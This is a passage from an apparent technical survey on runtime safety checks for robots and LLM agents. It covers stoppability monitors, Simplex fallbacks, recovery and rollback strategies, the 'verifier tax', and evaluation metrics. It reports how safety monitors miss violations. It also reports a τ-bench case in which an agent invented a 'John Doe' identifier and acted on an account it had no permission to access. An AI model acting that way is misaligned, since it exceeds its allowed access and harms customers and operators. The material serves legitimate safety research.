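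An emergency stop can fail on a humanoid robot. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a monitor to predict, while the robot works, whether it could stop safely at that moment. The system in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) decides whether to attempt a stop when it receives the stop command, because a controlled fall can be better in the middle of a fast run. In simulation, it brought the robot to a stable stand from 96.4 percent of 179,650 starting states. Its predictions that a stop would work were right 99.78 percent of the time, but it also predicted success for 3.89 percent of the states from which the stop failed.

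### Safe fallbacks and the Simplex architecture

A safe fallback is a behaviour that the robot can start from its current state and that keeps it out of hazardous situations from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes one that saved a life. In 2016 a student pilot fainted in an F-16, and the plane dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

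The Simplex architecture is a general design for such takeovers. It has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that chooses which one is in control. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, where a secondary controller based on the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. In a kitchen robot, the complex controller could be a vision-language-action model, and the simple one might slow the arm, keep the pan level and lower it onto a surface reserved for hot things.

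Like a shield, the decision module has to act before a violation becomes unavoidable. Let $A$ be the set of states that satisfy every safety constraint. The recoverable set $R$ is a part of $A$ that the robot never leaves once the simple controller takes over:

$$x(t_0) \in R \ \Rightarrow\ x(t) \in R \subseteq A \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_0.$$

The state $x$ must be in $R$ at the moment of switching. $R$ resembles the winning region but may be smaller, because it depends on one particular fallback instead of the best possible behaviour.

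The decision module also works in steps, and the robot keeps moving between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common remedy of shrinking $R$ by the furthest the state can move in one step and switching as soon as the state leaves this smaller set.

In an invented example, a robot carries soup toward a stationary person at its top speed of 1 metre per second. The hardest braking that keeps the soup in the pan is 0.5 metres per second squared, so stopping takes

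$$\frac{1^2}{2 \times 0.5} = 1 \text{ metre}.$$

If the decision module runs ten times a second, the robot can travel another 10 centimetres before the next decision, so it has to switch at least 1.1 metres away. If the decision depends on a vision-language guard that takes 0.7 seconds, the distance grows to 1.7 metres. With an empty pan, the robot could brake at 2 metres per second squared and stop within 25 centimetres. The decision module therefore needs accurate information about what the robot is carrying, because an error can delay the switch until it is too late.

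An estimate of $R$ that is too large is unsafe, while one that is too small makes the simple controller take over needlessly. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce needless switches by preparing several fallback controllers and calculating in advance where each can recover. The decision module then uses the results that fit the current conditions. Their system kept a path-following robot safe when they injected faults, and also protected a controller trained by imitation.

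A fallback is difficult to verify in advance if it is itself a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with checks during operation. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoid collisions, even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands.

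### Substitute, replan, retreat or roll back

After blocking an action, the check could take over fully, substitute another action, have the planner make a new plan, move the robot back, or try to undo what the robot has done.

**Substituting an action**, as an overriding shield does, requires a list of actions that are safe in the current state and a way to pick the one most useful for the task. Substitution is fast because it doesn't involve the planner, but the planner may therefore keep proposing the blocked action, and the robot then repeats the substitute indefinitely. The substitute can also be dangerous in ways the rules don't cover. For example, replacing "carry the pan past the child" with "put the pan down" is sensible in most cases but dangerous if the nearest surface is the child's table.

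**Replanning with an explanation** requires a reason the planner can use and an up-to-date description of the kitchen. "The burner is still on" is much more helpful than "Blocked by rule 14". The robot also needs a safe way to wait, since a language model may take several seconds to answer. The planner can keep proposing the same plan in different words, or find another unsafe route that no rule covers. Taheri and colleagues' RuleGraph repairs a plan a limited number of times, then revises the goal, and refuses if no safe and feasible goal remains.

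**Retreating** requires a known earlier position and a clear path back to it, but someone may have stepped behind the robot in the meantime. If the pan is already slipping, moving back also gives it more time to fall. Shan and colleagues' robot keeps its grip while it retreats. The model may well propose the same movement again from the earlier position, so the robot makes a protective stop after three rejections in a row.

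**Rolling back** is more ambitious because it is meant to restore the surroundings as well as the robot's position. This requires a record of the earlier state and an action that reverses each step. Software can often restore a database exactly, but some physical actions, such as pouring soup, can't be reversed. The reversing action can also be dangerous. In a system described below, the listed rollback for grasping an object is to release it and pull the arm back. This is fine for a block on a table, but if the robot is holding a pan in mid-air, releasing it causes the spill that the check was supposed to prevent.

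A limit on attempts keeps a robot from retrying forever, but someone still has to decide what happens when it reaches the limit. A fail-open system lets the blocked action through, and a fail-closed system halts. Halting is usually the better default, but a robot beside a lit burner should turn the burner off as a last resort.

### Tests of recovery and rollback

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested recovery with a simulated arm on a mobile base. They put a separate software layer, which they call runtime governance, between the planner and the robot. It checks each request, watches the execution and chooses a response when something goes wrong, such as a limited number of retries, a rollback or a request for human help. They injected failures such as missed grasps, blocked paths and timeouts:

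| System | Successful recoveries | Successful rollbacks | Average recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 33.4% | 0% | 1.28 s |
| Checks before execution, in the style of RoboGuard | 38.3% | 0% | 0.99 s |
| Safety checks inside each skill | 58.0% | 41.1% | 0.60 s |
| Runtime governance | 90.7% | 53.3% | 0.17 s |

In a separate test, removing only the recovery component lowered the rate of successful recoveries from 93.0 to 31.1 percent. A check that only filters plans evidently does little to help a robot recover when an action fails halfway through.

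The exact rates are weak evidence about real robots, because Qin and colleagues set many of the underlying probabilities. The simulated watcher detected violations with preset probabilities averaging 60 percent, and its measured detection rate was 61.3 percent. Where a skill had a rollback, each attempt worked 88 to 92 percent of the time. The overall recovery rate of 53.3 percent would therefore mean that about four in ten failures involved a skill without a rollback, such as inspecting an area. The watcher detected only 24.8 percent of cases in which a person came too close, mainly because it monitored this in just one of the four simulated environments. The team also injected only failures that they considered recoverable, and their recovery metrics don't include accidents during recovery.

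*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) addresses harm that has already begun. It gives a language-model agent rules for recognizing an incident after each step and repairing the situation, for example by deleting a sensitive file that the agent has copied to an unprotected folder. A simulated household robot controlled by GPT-5 caused incidents in 143 of 250 dangerous tasks. AIR detected all 143 and repaired 134, with no false alarms on 50 safe tasks.

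On average, AIR took 8.6 seconds to confirm an incident and another 22.2 seconds to repair it, which is a long time when the hazard is a fork in a running microwave. It also relies on the agent that caused the incident to carry out the repair. After the repair, it ends the original task without completing it.

### The verifier tax

Blocking dangerous actions doesn't ensure that the task gets done safely. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) named this problem and measured it in software agents that handled airline bookings and retail orders in the τ-bench benchmark. The agents ran on two fairly small open models. In the version with a safety verifier, the model running the agent also checked each proposed action against the company's rules. If it rejected an action, the agent received the reason and could try again.

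The verifier intercepted up to 94 percent of rule-breaking proposals. Yet the agents rarely completed a task without breaking a rule:

| Model and tasks | Completed safely, without verifier | Completed safely, with verifier | Completed with a violation, without verifier | Completed with a violation, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
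| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

The main cause was invented identifiers. In one case, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so an agent without a verifier looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The database accepted this, and the agent completed the task on an account it had no permission to access.

After a rejection, agents completed the task in at most about one case in five. They almost never completed it after safety rejections in the retail tasks, although the GPT-OSS-20B result is based on only three rejections. When an agent received three rejections in a row, the reason was the same each time, so more attempts would hardly have helped. The system then let the last proposal through, which happened in only 28 episodes. The verified agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as agents without planning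 and verification stages.

These agents almost never completed a task safely even without the verifier, so their failures can't be attributed to blocking, and the extra computation achieved very little. The 94 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the violations that remained, presumably because the verifier often failed to recognize invented identifiers. Dantas and colleagues treat the verifier tax as a central finding in their survey, but caution that it rests on this one study and needs replication.

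Blocking actions doesn't have to reduce task completion. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used tasks from the same benchmark with formal rules about the order of actions. When the model starts to write a forbidden action, the paper's system, Agent-C, makes it generate another until one complies. Agents with Agent-C never broke the rules. The share of tasks completed in compliance with the rules rose from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5. With the open model Qwen3-32B on retail tasks, it rose from 25.5 to 53.3 percent, while a guardrail that relies on a language model's judgment lowered it to 9.6 percent. The two studies used different models and rules, but together they suggest that how much blocking reduces task completion depends heavily on whether the agent can find a safe alternative.

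Task completion also varies widely for household robots. With Yang and colleagues' temporal-logic monitor, which sends the planner the reason an action was blocked, robots finished nearly all tasks. ProbGuard's strictest setting, which halts the robot, prevented most tasks from being completed.

### Measures for a fair comparison

Miss and false alarm rates describe a check's verdicts, so a comparison of complete systems also has to record what happens afterwards. Each task has one of four outcomes:

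| | No hazardous situation | A hazardous situation |
|---|---|---|
| **Task completed** | Soup served, burner off | Soup served, burner still on |
| **Task not completed** | Robot declines before lighting the burner | Robot halts beside the lit burner |

The safe completion rate is the share of all tasks in the top left cell. The two cells in the bottom row need separate counts, because a robot that declines a task is much safer than one that abandons it halfway. Sah and colleagues count both as failures. Observers should keep watching after the robot stops, because some hazards take time to develop, such as a pan boiling dry. They should also judge hazards independently of the check's own rules.

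Evaluations should measure both the time added to safe tasks and the time from the first sign of danger until the robot reaches a safe state. AIR lengthened safe tasks from 27.4 to 39.6 seconds on average. For the time to reach a safe state, the slowest cases matter most. Jäger and colleagues' decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average but 4.13 at worst, almost 150 times as long. Both are fast enough for their robot, but in a slower system with a similar spread, the average would hide the slowest cases.

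The remaining measure is harm during recovery, or the share of interventions that lead to an accident before the robot is safe again. It has to include interventions caused by false alarms, when the robot was safe until the check stepped in. In the first section's example, the check blocked two dangerous actions and about thirty safe ones, and all 32 interventions start a recovery. If both dangerous actions would have caused accidents, and each recovery causes an equally serious one with probability $p$, the check prevents two accidents and causes $32p$. It does more harm than good if

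$$p > \frac{2}{32} \approx 6\%.$$

With ten times as many false alarms, a recovery that goes wrong once in 150 attempts would be enough to cancel the benefit.
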